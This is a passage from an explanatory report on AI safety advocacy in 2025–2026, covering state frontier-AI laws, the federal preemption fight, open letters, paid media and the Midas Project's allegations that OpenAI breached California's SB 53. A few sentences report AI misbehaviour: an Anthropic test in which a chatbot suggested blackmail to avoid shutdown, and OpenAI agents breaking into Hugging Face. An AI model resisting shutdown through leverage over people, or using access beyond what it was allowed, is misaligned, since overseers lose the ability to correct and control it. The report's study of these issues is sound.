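New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, before California finished work on SB 53. The bill, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) presents the signing as a win over millions of dollars of industry lobbying.

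But Hochul had obtained an agreement to change it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million and adopted California's revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. New York went further than California in one respect, by letting a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write additional rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

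Illinois brought back the audits that California had dropped. Under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it is following its framework. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report.

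| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | The same, plus a yearly independent audit |
| Threshold for full duties | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue |
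| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Backers include | Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action, Anthropic | Tech Oversight Project, bereaved parents | Secure AI Project, Anthropic, OpenAI |

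In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic supported two more Californian bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. Both began in 2025 as attempts to set up outside checks on AI. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify models, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors.

### Who got the laws passed?

The safety groups' work is easiest to see in California. They co-sponsored both bills and continued after the veto, in what Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) calls a "multi-year campaign". They also assembled an unusually broad coalition. The committee's list of SB 53's supporters has more than 50 entries, although Encode appears three times under different names. The list includes the Future of Life Institute, the Midas Project and the Existential Risk Observatory, as well as California's main union federation, the service workers'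 union SEIU, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction. PauseAI and ControlAI are not listed, but that does not mean they opposed the bill.

The coalition's argument to Newsom focused more on child safety than on extinction. KQED quotes a letter from more than 20 technology and youth safety groups, with Encode as a main organiser, which argued that similar rules for social media would have left children safer. New York's campaign also relied on parents. A week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, parents, including some who had lost children to the harms of chatbots and social media, urged her to do so in a letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. The group credited them with pushing the bill "over the finish line". It had campaigned for the bill itself, so its account is not neutral, but it had no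 obvious reason to overstate the parents' role.

In Illinois, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project was among the advocates who helped shape SB 315, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. The Daily Herald found that late amendments addressed concerns from the Secure AI Project, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency by clarifying who could be an auditor and how to protect company secrets. TechNet, an industry coalition, still complained that auditors would make subjective judgements without national standards. The bill passed the House unanimously and lost only five votes in the Senate.

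The groups therefore helped write these laws, but the governors limited how far the laws went. Newsom vetoed the stronger bill, and his experts' report became the outline of the weaker one. Hochul made her changes after both houses had passed the RAISE Act. Company support also makes the groups' influence harder to measure, since a bill that OpenAI and Anthropic both back might have passed with less campaigning. However, the companies could back a bill only after someone had brought it forward, and in California the groups did that after the first bill was vetoed.

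### The fight over preemption

In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of the federal budget bill. States that kept enforcing their laws would have lost federal money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, moved to delete the moratorium, and the Senate agreed on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

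Americans for Responsible Innovation and other safety groups had lobbied against the moratorium, but so had many people with different concerns, and a Republican senator led the revolt. The result therefore cannot be credited to any one campaign. Senators were also less firmly opposed to the idea than the margin suggests. Butler (2025) recounts in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that by September Cruz was calling his moratorium "not at all dead". In December, another push in Congress was failing.

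President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, replied that an executive order could not block states, and Newsom accused Trump of trying to enrich himself and his associates, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. Eight days after the order, Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* calls the first major state AI law to pass in defiance of it.

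Much of the order then stalled. The Justice Department set up its task force in January, but National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* found that the Commerce Department's review of state laws and a planned Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement were stuck. In July, the FTC did ask for comments on a statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as partly preempted.

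Federal pressure may have had more effect on individual states. In Utah, the Republican representative Doug Fiefia wrote HB 286, which was much like SB 53 but added protections for children. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the White House told the state Senate's Republican leader the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate. Fiefia later unseated a state senator with 69.5% of the primary vote. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were challenging the 2024 law in court. No judge had ruled, so Colorado may have been responding to the lawsuits, to local objections or to both.

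In March the White House asked Congress for a national AI law. Its framework would let states keep enforcing general laws that protect children and consumers, but states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). That would rule out most of what the safety groups had won. Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) noted that any such law would need some Democratic votes in the Senate.

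On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a possible compromise, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the largest developers would face independent audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In return, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI systems.

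The draft offered stronger oversight than any state had enacted, but hardly anyone defending state laws wanted it in exchange for preemption. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) listed unions and consumer advocates among those reacting to the draft, and reported that House Democrats had rejected it within hours. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court.

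Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would still have barred states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the three subjects at the centre of the state laws. After the election, Trahan changed her position and on 19 November proposed "floor preemption", under which a state law more protective than the federal one would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the problem of who would decide whether a state law is more protective.

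The industry's main argument for preemption is cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. It estimates that a single national standard would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035, nearly all through extra tax revenue from faster use of AI. That estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, argues more convincingly that small firms may withdraw from some states if each state defines AI products differently (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But this is a weak objection to SB 53 and its successors, because their main duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue.

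At the start of December 2026, no federal statute preempts the state safety laws. Trahan has not released the full text of her new version. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not accepted her changes and that she may go ahead without him. Fiefia plans to bring his Utah bill back.

Blackburn, governors of both parties, attorneys general and state legislators did much of the visible work of holding off preemption, and most of the people involved were not existential-risk campaigners. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, contested the executive order, the White House framework and the FTC's plan in turn. The safety groups probably made their larger contribution earlier, by helping to create state laws that were worth defending.

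### Do modest laws lead to stronger ones?

The history of independent audits is the best evidence that the state laws lead to stricter ones. In September 2025, California rejected an audit requirement, even one that would not have started until 2030. Ten months later, Illinois required annual audits, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. By November 2026, Trahan's proposal included audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement. The state laws also give officials a legal definition of catastrophic risk and a system for receiving incident reports, both of which a stricter law could use. The laws' sponsors have kept pushing for more, and were among the state lawmakers who pressed the companies in September to agree on slowing down.

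The opposing argument is that such laws make a dangerous race look supervised. Anthropic told the California committee that SB 53 "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. A company can therefore comply without changing much, then cite its compliance when someone proposes a pause. Newsom's warning about a false sense of security applies more to the law he signed than to the bill he vetoed. None of the three state laws lets an official stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model.

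Wisor, who helped to write the Illinois law, told Dougherty that a developer could do everything in its framework, pass its audit and still release something risky. As a next step, he wants outside evaluators to judge whether a model is ready for release, which would restore some of what SB 1047 had required.

Modest state laws can also lead to limits on stronger ones. The FRONTIER Act adopted the disclosure, audits and incident reports that states had pioneered, and its July version used them as grounds for stopping states from going further. The election changed that version's prospects, but the safety groups cannot count on similar luck each time.

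On balance, the audits show that a modest law can make a stronger one easier to pass. The process may still be too slow, because Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028 and Jacob Coxon's warning was about the end of the decade.

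## What do open letters and public advertising achieve?

The organisers of an open letter bargain over its wording with the people they want to sign it, much as the safety groups had to bargain with governors and companies over the wording of the state laws. Each detail they add, such as a deadline, a measurable limit or the word "stop", gives some prominent person a reason to refuse. A vaguer text attracts more signatures but makes it unclear what the signatories would accept in practice.

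### What five letters asked for

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's staff wrote *Pause Giant AI Experiments* with advice from Stuart Russell, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The letter demanded that companies halt training for six months, and outsiders could check whether they did. The institute hoped the companies would use the time to agree on how to proceed more safely, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

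The letter's demand was clear, but some signatories soon qualified their support, and the institute conceded that not all of them agreed with it "a hundred percent". In interviews with 37 experts who had signed, many said they had neither expected nor wanted a pause. They said they had signed to alert the public, to hurry regulators, or to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zuckerman's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories, along with Turing Award winners, philosophers and politicians. The statement doesn't call on anyone specific to take a specific action, so signing it didn't require Altman or Amodei to change anything at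 their companies.

The open letter has been of some use despite its vagueness. ControlAI's statement for British legislators almost certainly refers to it, and a legislator who has never thought about the subject can rely on the names of the letter's eminent signatories.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urges governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its website lists several possibilities, such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions and forbidding systems that can copy themselves without human permission, but the campaign endorses none of them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's head of information security and the Chinese developer Z.ai could therefore sign the same document as PauseAI.

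A month later, the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence specifically called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, though its wording still left room for disagreement. Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The institute's announcement lists an admiral, evangelical leaders, Prince Harry and five Nobel laureates as supporters, but no chief executive of a frontier AI company. Two such executives had signed the vaguer one-sentence statement in 2023.

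In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

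Nate Soares of MIRI, who went through this letter clause by clause, welcomed it as progress but thought it softened the danger. The letter says society may need "the option to buy time"; he would have written "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, preferred Soares's version on its merits but supported the published one, because "stop" would have lost many signatories. He argued that the letter went about as far as it could while keeping so many important names.

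The signatories held a wide range of views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive, while a colleague who signed the same text wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping." The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also reported disagreement among the signatories. Their agreement on the text is good evidence that many insiders want a way to slow or stop development, but it gives little indication of when they would use it.

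| Letter | Organiser and date | Demand | Signatories | What the addressees did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause Giant AI Experiments | Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Companies stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810 by May 2026: AI researchers, executives and members of the public | The companies carried on |
| Statement on AI Risk | Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Extinction risk becomes a global priority | AI scientists, company heads, philosophers, politicians | The text has no specific addressee |
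| Global Call for AI Red Lines | French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a Berkeley research centre, September 2025 | Governments agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 | More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations by July 2026 | Diplomats discussed it; the organisers' July account mentions no treaty negotiations |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Prohibition until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | More than 700 public figures at launch; 134,015 people by June 2026 | British and American legislators introduced bills in September 2026; neither is law |
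| Pacing the Frontier | AI company employees, July 2026 | The US government supports work on tools for slowing AI development | 1,324 employees by 2 August 2026 | Trump rejected guardrails, then agreed with Xi on a channel for AI incidents |

### Who is on the lists?

The Statement on Superintelligence had more than 700 signatures from scientists, political figures and celebrities when it appeared on 22 October 2025, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). By that evening the Future of Life Institute counted over 15,000. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* soon reported more than 50,000, and the total was 134,015 by 17 June 2026. Most of the growth must have come from the public, since anyone can sign online.

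The Future of Life Institute checks the email address behind every signature it publishes, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review each entry. It reserves the word "verified" for people it has contacted directly or who have publicly announced their support. The figure of 134,015 therefore counts people who took a minute to fill in a form, not experts or confirmed identities.

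The Future of Life Institute became more careful in 2023, after someone shared the pause letter on social media too early and people added false names. Nine days after the letter's date, the institute said that it had improved its process and that the names at the top of the list were genuine. The letter had passed 30,000 signatures by its first anniversary, and the institute's *FLI Open Letters* showed 31,810 at the end of May 2026, a gain of fewer than 2,000 after the first year.

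The Global Call is more selective. It invites only people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement" to sign, and its staff review each one. More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed at launch, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025).

"Pacing the Frontier" had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), and 1,324 when the software developer Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August. An early tally reproduced by thezvi, which took workforce sizes from LinkedIn, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. Most staff had not signed, but the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, whose signatures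 carry more weight than those of most employees.

### From letters to a "pro-human" movement

The Future of Life Institute has organised open letters on AI, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons since 2015. In 2026 it put more of its effort into building a coalition and reaching a mass audience.

It helped to coordinate the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the coalition finished in New Orleans after several workshops and published on 4 March. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) counts 33 principles under five themes, while Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* counts 34. The principles include labels that tell people when they are dealing with a bot, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain serious harms. The declaration's web page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, also calls for off-switches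 on powerful systems and rejects designs that let AI copy itself, improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown.

The Declaration is far more detailed than any of the letters, yet it won support from labour unions, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. It did so by including something that each supporter cares about. A union can sign to protect jobs and a church to protect children, without having to believe that AI might cause extinction. But the Declaration does not rank its principles, so a politician could pass a labelling law, claim to have acted on the Declaration, and do nothing about the development of superintelligence.

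The same mixture appeared on 15 September, when the institute gathered more than 650 people in Washington for its Pro-Human Assembly. Greg Casar, the Democratic co-author of the American superintelligence bill, called for a ban on systems too powerful for humans to control. Chip Roy, a Republican from the neighbouring Texas district, talked about unemployment and the dignity of work, according to The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026). That week Trump dismissed warnings that guardrails were needed as part of a "hoax".

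The institute's advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", began on 9 February in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Combs (2026), in *'Protect what's human'*, called it an "$8 million advertising blitz", but the institute had not committed to spending the full amount. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, wrote that it "could spend up to" $8 million. North Carolina's share was $1.2 million, according to Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to 'protect what's human'*.

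The two advertisements, "Hands" and "Wisdom", show carpenters, farmers and parents with their children. Their message is that tools have always helped people but never replaced them. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's chief executive, was much blunter in an interview about the campaign. He spoke of risks to "the human race as a whole" and said there was "a year or two to get a handle on things". At a minimum, he called for outside testing of AI systems before companies release them, as with new drugs.

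The Alliance for Secure AI tried a more frightening approach in June 2025, when it bought a six-figure ad campaign aimed at Washington. One clip showed Senator Ted Cruz asking Elon Musk about the odds of "killer robots annihilating humanity", according to QOSHE's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025).

A viewer moved by "Hands" might want job protection, limits on chatbots for children or a halt to superintelligence. This range makes the advertisements easy to agree with, but it also makes their effect hard to identify. All five states elected a senator in November, and two days after the vote Kleinman (2026), the institute's head of US policy, declared in *Statement* that "the pro-human movement is winning". Many others were also spending on the subject. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections)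 backed by technology investors and executives, had raised over $100 million by June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Measuring the effect of the institute's advertisements would require comparing similar places where people did and did not see them.

### Paying people who already have an audience

Some groups now pay online creators to carry their message, since creators can reach far more people than the groups' own channels. The videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel received a combined total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator received 1.6 million, and an episode of Hank Green's science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million. The figures come from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, in which Andrea Miotti of ControlAI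 spoke of a "massive awareness gap with the public".

The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through its digital media accelerator, which has a planned budget of $100,000 a month, according to the application form. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley trained about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required 60% of the content they made in that time to deal with AI's effects on society. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mainly discusses AI and work. Her audience is about 70% women and includes many people from the African diaspora, and she thinks her viewers might otherwise not hear from the AI safety community at all.

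A view count does not show how many different people watched, whether they stayed for the sponsor's message, or whether they believed it. SciShow's viewers came for a science programme, and many would have watched an episode on another subject. Green himself says he leans towards the view that "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he wants his audience to hear several opinions. ControlAI could learn more from the number of viewers who later joined its mailing list or wrote to a legislator. Even those actions may not lead to a change in policy, since emails from ControlAI's British subscribers have won over very few legislators.

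Chasing views can also change the message. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which Anthropic's chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and it then reached 10 million views. The research was the same under both titles, so the extra views are better evidence of the word's appeal than of how well people understood the experiment.

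Public campaigning also has a political downside. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money going to opposing camps had polarised the field just when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention. The industry's super PACs already call the campaigners "doomers". But the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI. If that is right, groups that rely on public pressure have little choice but to try to reach more people.

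### Do letters advertise the products?

Warning that a product might end civilisation also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may please investors and customers. The Future of Life Institute faced this criticism within days of publishing its 2023 letter. It replied that several companies were openly trying to build AI that could match the best humans at almost any task, and that no natural law prevented this. It added, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this", but said that if they were right, the implications were profound. This is a fair defence of issuing the warning, but it does not settle the complaint, because a true warning can still help sales.

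The charge that open letters serve AI companies' interests is weak against *Pause Giant AI Experiments* and the Statement on Superintelligence, because a company that complied would have to stop developing its most valuable future products. It is stronger against "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, suspects that companies asking for guardrails want what AT&T got after 1913, when regulation protected its telephone monopoly for decades. Mark MacCarthy, who studies antitrust policy at Georgetown University, told The National that the comparison was not quite accurate, and supported compulsory safety tests.

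But marketing is an unlikely motive for the 267 employees who signed anonymously on the first day. The letter also drew attention to a break-in that had embarrassed OpenAI. Many signatories were probably sincere, and their employers could easily endorse the letter because it didn't yet require the companies to do anything.

### Do they change anything?

The 2023 pause letter did not achieve the pause it demanded. Silicon Valley did not heed it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025), and Musk founded his own AI company after signing it. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) admitted in *The Pause Letter* that "if anything they have sped up". He pointed instead to what governments had done since: President Biden's executive order on AI, a declaration by 28 countries at the first AI Safety Summit, and the European Union's AI Act.

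The Act is a poor example of the letter's influence, because the institute's FAQs, written nine days after the letter's date, already listed it among the measures the institute had supported. The order and the summit came after the letter, but so did months of public excitement and worry about ChatGPT, which may also have contributed to them. The institute reported a more direct effect that March, when UNESCO used the letter to urge its member states to move faster on its AI ethics principles.

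Two readers who commented on thezvi's post in 2026 disagreed about whether open letters influence policy. One, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, found them very useful because officials know they cannot judge the subject themselves and can point to a credible list of names to justify acting. The other thought employees' letters work when they pressure managers, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return, but not when they try to change American foreign policy. He compared the signatories to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons and had little say in what governments did with the weapons.

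Others have at least used similar language to "Pacing the Frontier". On 4 September, the lawmakers behind the three state safety laws wrote in a letter on the New York State Assembly website that coordinated efforts to "pace the frontier" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Eight days later, Amodei used the same phrase as the title of his essay. The employees may not deserve credit for the wording, since Anthropic had already written in June about the need to pace AI development. The word "pace" also suits the companies. Soares called it a "weasel-word", and it has allowed people to join a campaign about slowing AI without asking for a halt.

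Later that month, heads of state issued their own joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The Future of Life Institute responded by calling for pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. The institute has reason to be impatient with appeals. Its open letter against autonomous weapons, dated 2016 on its website, has 34,378 signatures, more than the pause letter. Yet in September 2026, ministers and UN officials at a forum it co-sponsored in New York were still asking states to begin negotiating a treaty on these weapons.

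## What does watchdog work consist of, and what has the Midas Project found?

Watchdog work checks whether companies keep the promises they have made. The Midas Project, an American nonprofit, specialises in this. Tyler Johnston founded it and was for a time its only full-time employee. By autumn 2026, at least two colleagues were also publishing its investigations or speaking to the press.

The Midas Project launched in June 2024, saying it would use public advocacy to make AI companies govern themselves better. It does not call for a general pause in AI development, so people can accept its findings whatever they think of one. Its first campaign was against Cognition, a fast-growing startup that builds software-writing agents and had told the public almost nothing about safety. The Midas Project asked Cognition to publish a policy on testing its products for dangerous abilities, as larger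 developers had already done.

Johnston applies the tactics of animal-rights watchdogs to AI companies, as he discusses in *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview. Animal-welfare groups persuade food companies to make pledges, such as to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain year, and then publicise the companies that fall behind. Johnston was cautious about how well this would work for AI. Answering potential donors' questions in *The Midas Project*, he wrote that he would at some point consider closing the group or changing its strategy if there were no signs of clear impact.

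### From a promise to a public finding

The work usually goes like this:

1. Collect a company's promises, with their dates and exact wording, from safety frameworks, voluntary pledges, corporate charters and public statements.
2. Save copies of the company's policies and record any changes, including those it does not announce.
3. Compare the wording with what the company does. The main evidence is often a system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's tests and safeguards.
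4. Publish any mismatch, with links that let readers check it.
5. Take the finding to journalists or, where a law applies, to a regulator.

A company's promise is easiest to check when it has a deadline. In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft safety framework and said it would finish a revised version within three months. In May, the Midas Project pointed out that xAI had missed the deadline, which anyone could confirm without inside information or technical knowledge.

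Most promises are harder to check. A company may promise "appropriate" safeguards, or say it will act when a model reaches a risk level that only its own staff can measure. Outsiders also see only what a company publishes. If a system card doesn't mention a test, the company may have skipped it or kept the result private. The Midas Project can prove that the public record has a gap, but usually not what happened inside the company.

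### Trackers, a dossier and a letter

The Midas Project keeps two running records of company promises. One, the Seoul Tracker, covers the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which PauseAI UK later accused Google of breaking. Sixteen companies initially signed the commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, promising to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The tracker shows which of them did so and how far their frameworks cover what they promised.

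The second record, Watchtower, lists changes to companies' safety policies. Each version of a policy was public at some point, but a company's website normally shows only the current one, so readers can't easily tell if the company has dropped a promise.

*The OpenAI Files*, which the Midas Project published with the Tech Oversight Project in June 2025, is a much larger work about one company. It covers OpenAI's restructuring, Sam Altman's honesty as chief executive, the company's safety practices, and its leaders' possible conflicts of interest. Most of the material came from earlier news reports, court filings, corporate records and statements by former employees, so readers who had followed OpenAI closely would have recognised a lot of it.

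The dossier's main contribution was to present separate episodes as a pattern. A rushed safety test, a restrictive contract for departing staff and a director's outside investment might each look like an isolated mistake when seen alone. Seeing them together is useful to a journalist or an official starting an inquiry, but a collection of complaints is selective by design. The dossier shows how often people had criticised OpenAI's leaders. It is less help in judging whether they behaved worse than the leaders of other AI companies, because the Midas Project has not published a comparable dossier on each of them.

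The Midas Project also organised an open letter about OpenAI's restructuring in August 2025. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit arm that capped investors' earnings. Any profit above the cap was supposed to benefit humanity. OpenAI now wanted to turn that arm into a more conventional company. It had already said in May that the nonprofit would keep control, so the letter focused on what control would mean in practice.

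The letter asked OpenAI seven questions, including whether the company would still have a legal duty to put its charitable mission before profit, whether the profit cap would remain, and which of the nonprofit's directors would receive shares. Nobel laureates and former OpenAI employees were among the first to sign, and the letter gathered more than 10,000 signatures.

Unlike the letters about pauses and superintelligence, this one asked mostly for information, so it could attract people who disagreed about AI policy but thought the public should know the terms of the deal. In October 2025, OpenAI completed the restructuring after negotiating conditions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The new company has no profit cap. The attorneys general had been examining the plan since well before August, so the conditions are weak evidence that the letter had any effect. OpenAI's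 lawyers responded to the campaign by subpoenaing the Midas Project that autumn.

### Did OpenAI break California's law?

Before 2026, a company that broke its own safety framework risked little except bad publicity. SB 53 added a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The Midas Project cannot bring a case under the law, but it can publish evidence for California's attorney general to use.

The Midas Project made its first allegation in February 2026, in the law's second month. Altman had said that GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first to reach OpenAI's "high" level of cyber risk. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing it without the extra safeguards that OpenAI's own rules required at this level. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, OpenAI replied that the rules required these only when a model combined high cyber risk with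 an ability to work on its own for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI presents as the safety framework that SB 53 requires. It also serves as a public summary of the company's safety arrangements under the EU's code of practice. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

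The second allegation concerned three releases after that date: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. On 14 September, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. According to Forlini, the framework commits OpenAI to giving every new model a tier from one to three in each of the four categories. The system cards for the three releases gave no tiers and had no sections matching the categories.

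The framework's wording is looser than this. OpenAI commits to estimating risks using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". It defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory, so it is hard to call the missing manipulation tier a breach. Under the chapter on risk assessment, OpenAI also reviews the tiers when deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, but does not commit to publishing them.

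A better case against OpenAI starts from SB 53, which requires it to publish a summary of its risk assessments, including those for loss of control, with each new frontier model. OpenAI states in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control.

If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control under the framework, it should have published a summary, and if it made no such assessment, it may have failed to follow the framework. It could avoid both problems by showing that Astra's system card already contains the summary under another name.

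OpenAI argues roughly that. It told Forlini that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53 and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations.

This reply is convincing for cyber risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two days before the model's release, rates Astra "Critical" under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The description of tier three in the newer framework is almost the same, so anyone who read both documents could work out the missing tier.

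The reply is weaker on loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of that risk. It does track AI self-improvement, which OpenAI's newer framework treats as one possible cause of loss of control, so OpenAI could claim to have partly covered the subject. Capital reports that Astra's documentation also discusses people's ability to control and direct the model, and describes a system that monitors for misaligned behaviour in real time. A court might accept those passages as a summary of an assessment, although describing how OpenAI monitors a model is different from concluding how dangerous it is.

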